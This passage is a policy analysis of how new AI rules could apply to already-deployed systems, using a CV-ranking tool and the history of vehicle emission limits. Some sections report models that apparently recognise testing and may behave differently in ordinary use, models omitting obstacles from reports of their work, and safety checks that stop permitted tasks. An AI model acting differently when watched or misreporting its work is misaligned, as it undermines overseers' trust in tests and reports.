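Measuring change from the original version would help. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose scoring a model on several broad capabilities before and after modification, then adding up the differences. Suppose three updates each raise a different score by four points. The largest change in any single score since the original version is four points, but the changes add up to twelve. With a threshold of ten, the model would count as new only if the regulator used the sum. The researchers leave the threshold to policymakers. Their method would also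 need adapting for a hiring tool, because a model can start ranking applicants with career gaps much lower while its general capabilities stay the same. To detect this, an authority would have to compare rankings for different groups of applicants.

### The cost of a broad test and of a narrow one

Suppose the CV company discovers in 2029 that its exempt tool marks down people who took time off to care for children. Retraining would fix this, but it would also change how the tool treats different groups. CERRE suggests that regulators use such a change as one of the signs of a substantial modification. The definition covers changes that affect compliance and does not clearly exclude those that improve it, so the company could lose its exemption by fixing the flaw.

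Under the Blue Guide, a provider that modifies an assessed product need not repeat tests on unchanged parts. But the CV company has no earlier tests or documentation to reuse, so a single repair that ends its exemption could oblige it to build the whole system of risk management, logging and human oversight from scratch. It might well leave the tool as it is and hope that no applicant can prove discrimination. Owners of old power plants have faced a similar choice over maintenance.

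CERRE warns the Commission against a test so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient test. The argument is still good, but the exemption has not begun, so nobody yet knows how many companies would hold back repairs.

Under a narrow test, the company could repair the tool without losing its exemption. It could also replace the software that reads CVs in 2028, the ranking model in 2029 and the user interface in 2030. None of the original tool would be left, but the company could still sell the replacement as exempt. As a backstop, CERRE suggests periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It concedes that reviews would be a burden, but a review every two years,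 for example, would cost a company far less than a conformity assessment for every update.

### A safe harbour for safety patches

The obvious remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that lets a provider make defined safety repairs without losing its exemption. It would work well for ordinary security patches. If the CV company closes a hole that could let hackers steal applications, the rankings should not change, and the company can confirm this by running old applications through the patched tool.

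The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, has a very similar definition of substantial modification. CERRE reports that the Commission's draft guidance on it distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones by whether they introduce new or greater risks, for instance by making a new kind of attack possible. The same test could work for AI, although the guidance covers only cybersecurity.

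Repairs to a model's behaviour are harder to protect. Retraining the CV tool to stop penalising career gaps will also change how it ranks other applicants, and may make it less accurate for older workers or people with foreign qualifications. A provider could also present the switch to a new general-purpose model as a safety patch when the new model is both safer and much more capable than the old one.

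A workable safe harbour would therefore have to be narrow. The provider would have to name the hazard it was repairing, add no new functions or uses, and keep test results from before and after showing that no group of applicants was materially worse off. Authorities could see those results on request and would compare the combined effect of all patches with the version on sale at the cut-off. The repair for career gaps could qualify. Replacing the whole model generally would not, even if the new one was safer on average. After such a replacement, the company would have to bring the tool into compliance, which is reasonable because the tool is largely a new product.

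The Commission could do some of this without new legislation. *Article 96* (European Commission) requires it to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice reproduced by the European Office of Cyprus, lists them among those it is preparing. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have been published by early December. The Commission has already issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for companies under that law.

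Guidelines could establish that a patch that only lowers risk does not "affect" compliance in the relevant sense, and set out how to judge an exempt system that nobody has assessed. The guidelines would not bind the courts, so a cautious company might still hesitate to rely on them. Legislators could give more certainty by writing the safe harbour into Article 111.

Even then, the safe harbour would only remove a penalty for repairing a known flaw. It would not require providers of exempt tools to look for flaws. Because the exemption has no end date, a provider could also keep an old product going indefinitely through repeated permitted patches. That risk is much smaller for tools intended for public authorities, because their providers could patch them freely only until August 2030, when they must comply however little the tools have changed.

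## Can a deployed AI model be brought up to a new standard?

Suppose legislators ended the exemption for the CV-ranking tool and gave its provider two years to comply. The provider could write the missing instructions for employers in a few days and test the tool for bias in a few weeks. Retraining it would take longer. If nobody kept a record of the original training data, the provider might never be able to produce one.

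The table groups duties by what they require of an old system. Outer safeguards are controls around a model that leave its parameters unchanged, such as output filters, new standing instructions or limits on who can use it.

| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model inside another product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reporting | Yes, except for facts about training that nobody recorded | Yes for the original developer, with the same exception; companies that modified a copy may know little about its origins | Yes, if the model's supplier shares what it knows |
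| New tests | Yes, at any time | Yes, and outsiders can run them too, but the results may not hold for modified copies | Usually, though the maker may need the supplier's help |
| Outer safeguards | Yes, for all customers at once | Only where whoever runs the copy adds them | Yes, if the maker can send updates to units already sold |
| Changes to the model itself | Often, but with side effects; removing knowledge for good is hard | The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it | Only if the maker can obtain a new version and install it |
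| Withdrawal and recall | Yes, within days, at a cost to customers who depend on the model | The developer can end its own downloads; existing copies remain | The maker can stop sales, but needs a remote connection or a physical recall to disable units already sold |

### The range of corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of what a developer can do if a model proves dangerous after release. They expected testing before release to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to other software. They drew on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins and listed measures from mild to drastic. A developer can block particular users or cap their hourly requests. It can also filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning the model or forbid high-stakes uses. The most drastic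 measures are taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines running it and destroying it.

These tools were planned for emergencies, but they can also bring an old system into line with a new rule, and a developer doesn't have to apply them to everyone at once. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer learns that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. It cuts the hourly limit for all customers except a pre-approved group, such as emergency services and energy companies. A regulator could phase in a restriction in a similar way, starting with the customers who can most easily do without the model.

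O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose developers control access, and consider restrictions on open-source models "largely unenforceable". They also expect developers to find it harder to shut down a model as more customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep later corrections possible by reserving the right to make them in customer contracts and by arranging fallbacks for customers. Legislators could require both at little cost, well before any upgrade deadline.

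### Records and tests

A provider can write most documents after a system is deployed. It can describe the system's purpose and known weaknesses at any time, and it can start reporting accidents immediately. Training history is harder to document because the evidence may no longer exist. Web pages that a developer copied in 2022 have since changed or vanished, and the developer may have discarded the code that filtered them. The developer also can't recover a list of the training data from the model, because training adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each batch of text without keeping a record of what the batches contained. Researchers can sometimes estimate whether a model was trained on a particular document, but they can't compile a full list this way.

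The CV company may be missing records because it obeyed the law. If it trained its hiring model on real applications, data protection rules may have required it to delete those of rejected candidates after a time. If it built the tool on someone else's open-weight model, it never had the records for that model.

Tests can make up for some of the missing information about how a system was built. An authority that cannot learn what a CV-screening tool was trained on can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and compare the rankings. A provider can run such a test on a hosted system at any time. Regulators and researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, although a result for the original may not hold for a copy that someone has since fine-tuned. Rules about how a system behaves today are therefore easier to apply to old systems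 than rules about how it was built.

Tests of the most capable general-purpose models are harder to interpret because some of these models show signs of recognising when they are being tested and may act differently in ordinary use. OpenAI found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If this trend is general, regulators may be able to trust test results slightly more for older models than for new ones.

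### Filters, instructions and access limits

Safeguards added around an old model can greatly reduce its failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports failure rates for AI agents on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0%, which fell to 4.3% with Auto-review, a check that can refuse actions the agent proposes. The newer GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 2.4% without the check and 1.8% with it.

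The check closed about 90% of the gap between the old model and the unassisted new one, without any retraining. But with the check on both, the old model still failed more than twice as often as the new one. The old model could have stayed in service under a regulatory limit of 5%, but a limit of 2% would have forced it out.

Changing a model's instructions costs even less. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models were new, but a provider can add instructions to a hosted model of any age. However, this kind of fix applies only to the product that contains the instructions, so a company that rents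 the same model and builds its own coding agent would have to write its own.

Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its extra safety checks sometimes slow, pause or stop permitted tasks. It says a flagged task stops if it runs through the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. A safeguard added to meet a new rule could break a product that a customer built around an old model's behaviour.

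Filters work best against outputs that are recognisably bad, such as working malware. They would do little to fix the CV tool, because a ranking that penalises career gaps looks like any other ranking. The provider could hide employment dates from the model before it scores an application, but the model might still infer a gap from a candidate's age and years of experience. A lasting fix would probably require changing the model.

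A maker can add safeguards to a product it has already sold only if it can still reach the product. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent the cars new software to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. The maker of a hospital scanner with no network connection would have to send a technician to each hospital that uses it.

### Changing the model itself

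Developers routinely adjust a finished model's behaviour by training it a little more. They can teach it to refuse certain requests or, in the CV tool's case, to rank people with career gaps fairly. This costs far less than training from scratch, but it may change other behaviour too, so the provider has to repeat its tests.

Making a model forget something is much harder. Training spreads what a model learns across its parameters, so no single file holds a given fact. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to behave well, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them.

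Later research on "unlearning", which aims to remove knowledge from a model, found a similar problem. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several methods to make models forget sets of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge had remained in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, had more success by filtering texts on dangerous biology out of the data before training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. Applying this method to an existing model, however, means retraining it from scratch, and the European Commission has said that providers of older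 general-purpose models need not do that in some circumstances.

Whether a provider can suppress a model's knowledge or must remove it depends on what the law requires. If a rule prohibits a hosted system from giving instructions for making a pathogen, suppression may be enough, because the provider controls who can retrain the model and can also filter its answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can undo the suppression. Suppression doesn't satisfy a rule that a model must not contain certain personal data or copyrighted text, even if the model stays on the provider's own servers. Legislators who want old models to comply would do better to regulate the models' outputs.

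### Retiring a hosted model

Developers often retire hosted models for commercial reasons, and these retirements give some idea of how a compulsory withdrawal would go. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though business customers could keep using it in customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

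Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but some of them were very attached to it. OpenAI had already removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Before the second removal, some users started building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called the change "painful" and the replacement inferior (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

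A regulator that ordered a popular model off the market should expect the same reaction, and the developer would not be free to give in. The regulator would also have to define withdrawal, since other companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT. Caswell (2026) observes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means deletion, and that some models keep running after they disappear from an app. An order to destroy every copy could be a mistake, because investigators can use a stored copy to test how the old model behaved.

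Businesses that have built products on a model have more to lose from its withdrawal than people who chat with it. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI shut off seventeen model versions in its API, along with the versions customers had fine-tuned from them, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). A recruitment firm that had fine-tuned one of them would have had to repeat the work on a successor and test the result. Suppliers don't always suggest a successor. Microsoft's Foundry service, through which companies rent models from many developers, is retiring 29 models between 7 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, and only nine have a named replacement, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*. A developer can therefore withdraw a model at short notice, but doing so can be hard on its customers, regardless of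 who pays for the change.

### Released weights

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model can run without contacting its developer. The developer can close its own download page. It can also forbid further use in a new licence, if the old one allows that, but it would have to find each holder to enforce the ban. If the European Commission asked the developer to recall such a model, the developer could do little about the copies already in circulation.

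The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that much of the wider use was hard to track. A company can build an adapted model into a product without disclosing its origin, and the product's buyers may then build it into something else. Aviation authorities can order software fixes because they know which aircraft are flying, but nobody keeps a register of model copies.

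According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees' two Republican chairmen warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That estimate draws on the history of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. For AI models, the chairmen refer in their own foreword to "months of work". The two figures are compatible, since one company might swap a model in months while a whole economy takes years to find every copy. But the comparison with Huawei is inexact, because replacing software doesn't require physical work on masts. It also suits the chairmen's case that the United States should build its own alternative to Chinese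 models.

One group of the chairmen's recommendations has the title "Know What Is Running", and an inventory is a sensible place to begin. Legislators can't oblige a downloaded file to do anything, but they can put duties on the businesses around it:

- The original developer can publish test results and warnings, and release a corrected version.
- Websites that distribute models can stop offering the old version or attach a notice to it.
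- Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can add filters and monitoring, or switch the model off, as they could with any hosted model.
- Deployers can keep a list of the models they use, test them and replace those that fail.

These duties would cover much ordinary commercial use, because companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash are easy to find, as is an employer that ranks applicants with an open-weight model. The duties would not reach a person who runs a model at home to make sexual images of a classmate, or a criminal who uses one to hack banks. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Chinese open-weight model most capable of hacking for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People who want the dangerous version will also ignore a corrected one. For this kind of misuse, a safety standard can be reliably imposed only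 before release.

### How long models stay in service

If developers replace their models every year or two, legislators gain little by requiring them to upgrade the old ones. OpenAI's model retirements are a useful guide. The table draws on the company's notices for ChatGPT and, for the API, on Digital Matters, including its *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026).

| Model | Where customers used it | Launched | Retired | Time in service |
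|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months, with a break in August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | API | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | API | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o, first version | API | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | API | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |

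Models disappear from the consumer app quickly but can last more than three years in the API, where other companies' products depend on them. Even API models turn over quickly compared with the pace of legislation. For example, OpenAI will have shut down o3 about eight months before the EU's August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models. A long phase-in can therefore amount to an exemption for hosted models, because the old ones are gone before the duty begins. Legislators worried about a particular danger in current models would need a deadline of months, which providers could meet for duties such as outer safeguards.

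Fast replacement improves safety only if the new models are safer, and they aren't always safer in every respect. The GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra and had also become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's adjustment only a partial remedy. A company can also replace the rented model inside its product while leaving its old software in place. If the CV company's scoring rules penalise career gaps, a better model won't necessarily help.

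The case for retrofits is strongest for AI inside durable products. A car or a hospital scanner can stay in use for ten years or more, and its AI may still be the version the maker installed at the factory. If legislators exempted existing units in 2028, patients and drivers could still be relying on AI built to the old standard in 2038. Customers also benefit from each upgrade for longer when a product has a long service life. But by the time a product needs an upgrade, its maker may have closed, or the maker's supplier may no longer support the model. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring makers to keep new products updatable for as long as people are likely to use them.

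## What did phased vehicle emission limits achieve?

Governments have been tightening limits on car exhaust for more than fifty years. They have tried most of the options open to AI legislators: ambitious deadlines, postponements, gradual phase-ins, exemptions for vehicles already on the road and, in California, a rule that made owners upgrade old diesel trucks.

### The 1970 Clean Air Act

On 31 December 1970, the US Congress ordered manufacturers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by at least 90% from the levels allowed for 1970 models. The deadline was the 1975 model year, with a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form smog, and carbon monoxide is poisonous. In June 1971, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the 1975 limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile,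 and specified the test for measuring emissions.

Congress knew that manufacturers could not yet build cars this clean. Economists call such a rule technology-forcing because companies have to invent something to comply. Congress had reason to doubt that carmakers would do so on their own. The health secretary had testified in 1967 that emission control tended to "meander along" without regulation, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay emission controls.

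The industry replied that the cuts were impossible. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the rule could stop car production and do "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*). Congress included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the manufacturer had made every good-faith effort to meet them, the technology was not available and the delay was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences would study feasibility independently, and the EPA could grant a suspension only if the Academy's findings did not rule one out.

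### The court case and the delays

Five manufacturers applied for suspensions in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data from about 500 test cars, only one of which had met the limits. None had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to stay compliant. The EPA still refused the applications in May, because it predicted that catalytic converters would be good enough by 1975. A converter's metal coating helps turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases.

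The manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The agency had adjusted the test results for lead in the fuel, wear and the difference between prototypes and production cars, often without explaining its figures. It had based its prediction for the three big carmakers on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car. The National Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

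The judges also weighed the consequences of two possible mistakes. An unnecessary one-year delay would add little pollution, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% fewer hydrocarbons than uncontrolled cars. Refusing a delay that companies turned out to need could do much more damage. The EPA could stop those companies from selling cars, but the court was sure the agency would never do so when about one American job in seven depended on the car. The agency would more likely relax the limits at the last minute to whatever the slowest company could achieve. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and would then have spent money on equipment that made its cars worse to drive while General Motors had to do less.

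The court said its ruling was "in no sense to be taken as any support for further suspensions". In April 1973, the EPA put off the 1975 limits by a year and set looser interim ones. By 1975, the full limits had been delayed again to the 1977 models, and manufacturers were asking for another suspension. That June, President Gerald Ford asked Congress to keep the current standards until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). Congress set new dates in 1977.

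| Pollutant | Limit implied by the 1970 Act | Original model year | Model year when that limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | 1994, after a looser limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

These dates come from Lee and colleagues. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls, gives 1983 for carbon monoxide, probably because the EPA could grant waivers for the first two years. Either way, the hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the original nitrogen oxide limit eighteen years late.

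### What the missed deadlines produced

In 1975, the year of the original deadline, manufacturers began fitting many new cars with catalytic converters, which they needed to meet the interim limits. A speech in the Congressional Record that year put progress at 83% of the final goal. The early "two-way" converters removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. In 1981, manufacturers introduced the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides but needs electronics to keep the mix of fuel and air within a narrow range. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits both devices to the 1970 Act, even though its deadlines were delayed.

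The full 90% reduction cost about $746 per car, according to an EPA estimate that Lee and colleagues cite. Buyers paid more, but car production continued. New cars now emit about 99% less pollution than new cars did in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

The 1970 Act set emission limits for cars and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. In 1975, Honda sold an engine that burned fuel more cleanly, Chrysler tried a "lean-burn" engine and most others chose catalytic converters. Lead ruins the catalyst in a converter, and carmakers could not change the fuel supply themselves, so the EPA required oil companies to make nearly lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974. Similarly, if the company behind the CV-ranking tool rented its model from a large developer, it might be unable to meet a strict deadline unless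 the developer had duties too.

Companies did not all take the Act equally seriously. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examined how the Act led to the new converters. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. Köhler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, summarize Gerard and Lave's argument that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the limits, since Congress had left the EPA few administrative options. Chrysler's motives are hard to prove, but the doubt was reasonable. The EPA's main sanction was to shut down much of the car industry, and the judges in *International Harvester* did not believe it would do so either. A fine for each car over the limit would have been easier to impose and therefore a more credible threat.

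### Evidence from patents

Converters might have arrived in the 1970s without the Act. One way to check is to see whether companies invented more when the rules were strict. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, collected US patents on emission control for cars. In their 2007 working paper, they counted 2,098 successful applications between 1970 and 1998.

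Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade, as the deadlines slipped. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then rose again around the time Congress passed stricter limits in 1990. The researchers measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two big laws. There was no such link in the years between, and one version of the analysis found a weak negative link for 1978–81, just after Congress had postponed the limits.

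Both carmakers and parts makers responded to the limits. The 1970 Act gave companies such as Corning and Engelhard a large new market for catalytic converter components. American firms also became more inventive than their foreign competitors in the US market, but only in the early years.

This is good evidence that strict limits encouraged invention, but weaker evidence that the delays discouraged it. Lee and colleagues think the industry may have largely worked out the three-way converter by the mid-1970s, but did not believe it could perfect the device in time. If so, patents may have fallen partly because the main inventions already existed. Patent counts also give a breakthrough and a minor improvement equal weight. The researchers could not tell whether carmakers had taken the money for emissions work from other research.

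### How a percentage phase-in works

The 1970 Act set one compliance date for a manufacturer's whole output. The EPA instead phased in its 1999 "Tier 2" standards, which capped nitrogen oxides at an average of 0.07 grams per mile. According to an EPA fact sheet (2004), the cap applied to 25% of a manufacturer's new cars and lighter trucks in 2004, 50% in 2005, 75% in 2006 and all of them in 2007. Heavier passenger trucks followed in 2008 and 2009. Vehicles not yet under the cap had to meet an interim standard, which for cars was an average of 0.30 grams per mile.

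Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 cars a year and does exactly what the law requires.

| Model year | Cars averaging 0.07 grams | Cars averaging 0.30 grams | Nitrogen oxides when all 1,000 cars drive one mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 250 | 750 | 242.5 grams |
| 2005 | 500 | 500 | 185 grams |
| 2006 | 750 | 250 | 127.5 grams |
| 2007 | 1,000 | 0 | 70 grams |

The manufacturer chooses which models to upgrade first, so it can start with those it was already going to redesign. Because the limit is a fleet average, some cars can emit more than 0.07 grams if others emit less. In 2004, the manufacturer could meet its quota of 250 with 125 small cars that emit 0.04 grams and 125 larger ones that emit 0.10.

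The rule also let manufacturers earn credits for vehicles that met the standard before 2004 and use them later, according to its text in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. If the company had sold 100 cars averaging 0.04 grams in 2003, it would have beaten the 0.07-gram standard by 0.03 grams per car. The credits would have covered 100 cars at 0.10 grams in a later year. This partly solves the problem that worried the judges in 1973, because a company that moves first gets credits it can use even if others catch up slowly.

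During the phase-in, from 2004 to 2006, the manufacturer sells 1,500 cars that each emit 0.23 grams per mile more than the new standard, and they continue to do so for as long as people drive them. If the EPA had instead waited until 2007 and applied the standard to every new car at once, the manufacturer would have sold 3,000 such cars. The phase-in therefore halves the number of cars over the standard compared with a single late deadline, but a single early deadline that the company could have met would have reduced it further.

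### Waiting for old cars to wear out

Both the 1970 limits and Tier 2 applied only to new vehicles. Owners could keep driving older cars, so the air improved only as fast as people replaced them.

Suppose a town has 15,000 cars, each of which lasts exactly fifteen years, and the manufacturer above supplies all 1,000 replacements a year. At the end of 2007, when every new car meets the Tier 2 standard, only 2,500 of the town's cars do. Half comply by the end of 2012. The full benefit arrives in 2021, when the last car built to the interim standard leaves the road, 22 years after the EPA adopted Tier 2 in 1999.

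Strict rules for new products can slow the replacement of old ones. The *International Harvester* judges worried that drivers would keep their old cars longer if 1975 models were expensive and stalled when cold, and that total pollution might then be higher than under the looser limits. Truck buyers have also rushed to buy existing models before new limits took effect.

A rule's scope matters as much as its date. The same 1973 ruling held that light trucks were not "light duty vehicles" and so fell outside the 90% cuts. Tier 2 was the first programme to put cars, light trucks and large SUVs under the same federal emission standards. It did not apply in full to the heaviest of these vehicles until 2009, by which time many American families were using trucks as cars.

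### California's rule for existing trucks

Diesel trucks last a long time, and the soot from their exhaust causes heart and lung disease. In December 2008, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted a rule for trucks already on the road instead of waiting for owners to replace them. CARB's *Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Overview* (2022) describes the rule as covering diesel vehicles over 14,000 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes) that operate in California, including those from other states. The rule affected nearly a million trucks, about 400,000 of them registered in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Truck and Bus Regulation*.

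The original schedule, reported by Automotive Fleet (2009), required truck owners to act in two stages. They would start fitting soot filters in 2011, and nearly all trucks would have them by 2014. Between 2012 and 2022, owners would also replace engines older than the 2010 model year, or the whole truck. CARB set the filter deadlines by engine age. Among the heaviest trucks, for example, those with 1996 to 1999 engines needed filters before those with 2000 to 2004 engines, which had until the start of 2013. Amendments changed the final deadline for having a 2010 or newer engine to 1 January 2023.

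In the 1970 Act, Congress demanded technology that did not yet work, whereas CARB told owners to buy filters and engines that were already on sale. Manufacturers had developed these earlier, under the limits for new trucks. Legislators could follow the same order with AI by first requiring new safety methods in new systems, then requiring older systems to adopt the methods that work.

A filter could cost an owner more than $10,000, and a new heavy truck more than $100,000. California offered $1 billion in funding, or only $2,500 for each truck registered in the state. Owners who fitted a filter still had to replace the engine or truck later, so they paid for both, but the filter delayed that replacement. According to CARB, owners who had not installed a filter by January 2014 and had no other flexibility option could no longer choose one and had to replace the engine or truck on schedule.

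California had imposed similar duties on container trucks at its ports slightly earlier. At the Port of Oakland, the share of trucks with filters rose from 2% in 2009 to 99% in 2013. Researchers who sampled the exhaust found that average emissions of black carbon, a major part of soot, fell by about three-quarters, and nitrogen oxides by about half. Ordinary truck replacement would have taken much longer to achieve this. However, older engines retrofitted with filters released more nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas. Results from one port do not measure the effect of the statewide rule, but they show how quickly a duty on existing vehicles can work.

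CARB amended the rule in 2011 and again in 2014. In 2014 it was worried about small companies that could not afford to comply, so it gave them more time and funding and widened the exemption for trucks that drive few miles. It also tried to be fair to companies that had complied on time. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that any truck with a filter by 2014 would not need replacing until 2023.

The California Trucking Association and a trucking company, Lawson Rock and Oil, sued CARB in 2014 over the amendments that relaxed its deadlines, arguing that the extra time put companies that had already paid for upgrades at a disadvantage. The judges in 1973 had much the same worry about Ford. The truckers won, and CARB had to rescind the amendments in 2018, according to its *Existing Regulation Summary*. Owners of heavy cranes, for instance, lost the flexibility they had been given and had to follow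 the replacement schedule.

California could also enforce the rule through vehicle registration. Since 2020, the state has refused to register trucks that do not comply, which makes it hard for haulage businesses to use them.

### Recent reversals

The limits on smog-forming pollutants arrived late but are still in force. Limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles have been less secure. On 12 February 2026, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. The repeal took effect on 20 April and did not change limits on traditional pollutants (Jones, 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). It also covers past model years, back to 2012 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). Massachusetts, California and others have challenged the decision, and their case was still pending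 on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

The European Union is softening its target for new cars. A 2023 law requires manufacturers to cut new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions by 100% from 2021 levels by 2035, which in effect bans new petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing the cut to 90%. Three of the European Parliament's main political groups agreed on 87.5% in October 2026 (Padeanu, *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*). The Parliament's environment committee backed that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30 (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Manufacturers could also offset some emissions with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU.

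The proposed cut of 87.5% would still let one new car in eight emit as much as the average car of 2021 if the other seven were electric. The 100% target remains in force until legislators finish changing it. The Parliament planned a further vote for December, according to *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026).

Long schedules have had mixed results. The EU reopened its target within three years of adopting it and almost ten years before the deadline, which gave opponents plenty of time to organise and carmakers a reason to wait. Tier 2 also took ten years from adoption to the final step, but it survived, perhaps because it was easier to meet and because manufacturers had to do something every year. By the time anyone could have campaigned against the last step, manufacturers had already paid for most of the changes. In the late 1990s, before Tier 2,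 carmakers even volunteered for an interim programme with limits stricter than the law required. Lee and colleagues explain that, in return, the EPA offered them stable rules and brought federal and Californian standards closer together.

Some of the gains from early steps also survive a later repeal. A car built in 2015 to meet a standard still has the same engine after the EPA repeals it. Hosted AI systems lack this protection, because if legislators repealed a rule on output filters, a provider could switch off its filters for every customer the same day.

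### What AI lacks

The biggest thing missing for AI systems is an agreed measurement. After the EPA turned Congress's 90% cut into gram-per-mile limits with a set test, courts could examine the evidence and manufacturers could check whether they had complied. Even then, the parties argued about lead in the fuel and how quickly a catalyst would wear out. For the CV-ranking tool, the parties would first have to agree on what to measure. A regulator could compare how often the tool shortlists men and women, or how it ranks pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap. A tool could do well on one test and badly on the other. OpenAI's published failure rates for its AI agents also depend heavily on which tasks it selects, so a "90% reduction in failures" would mean little without a common set of tasks.

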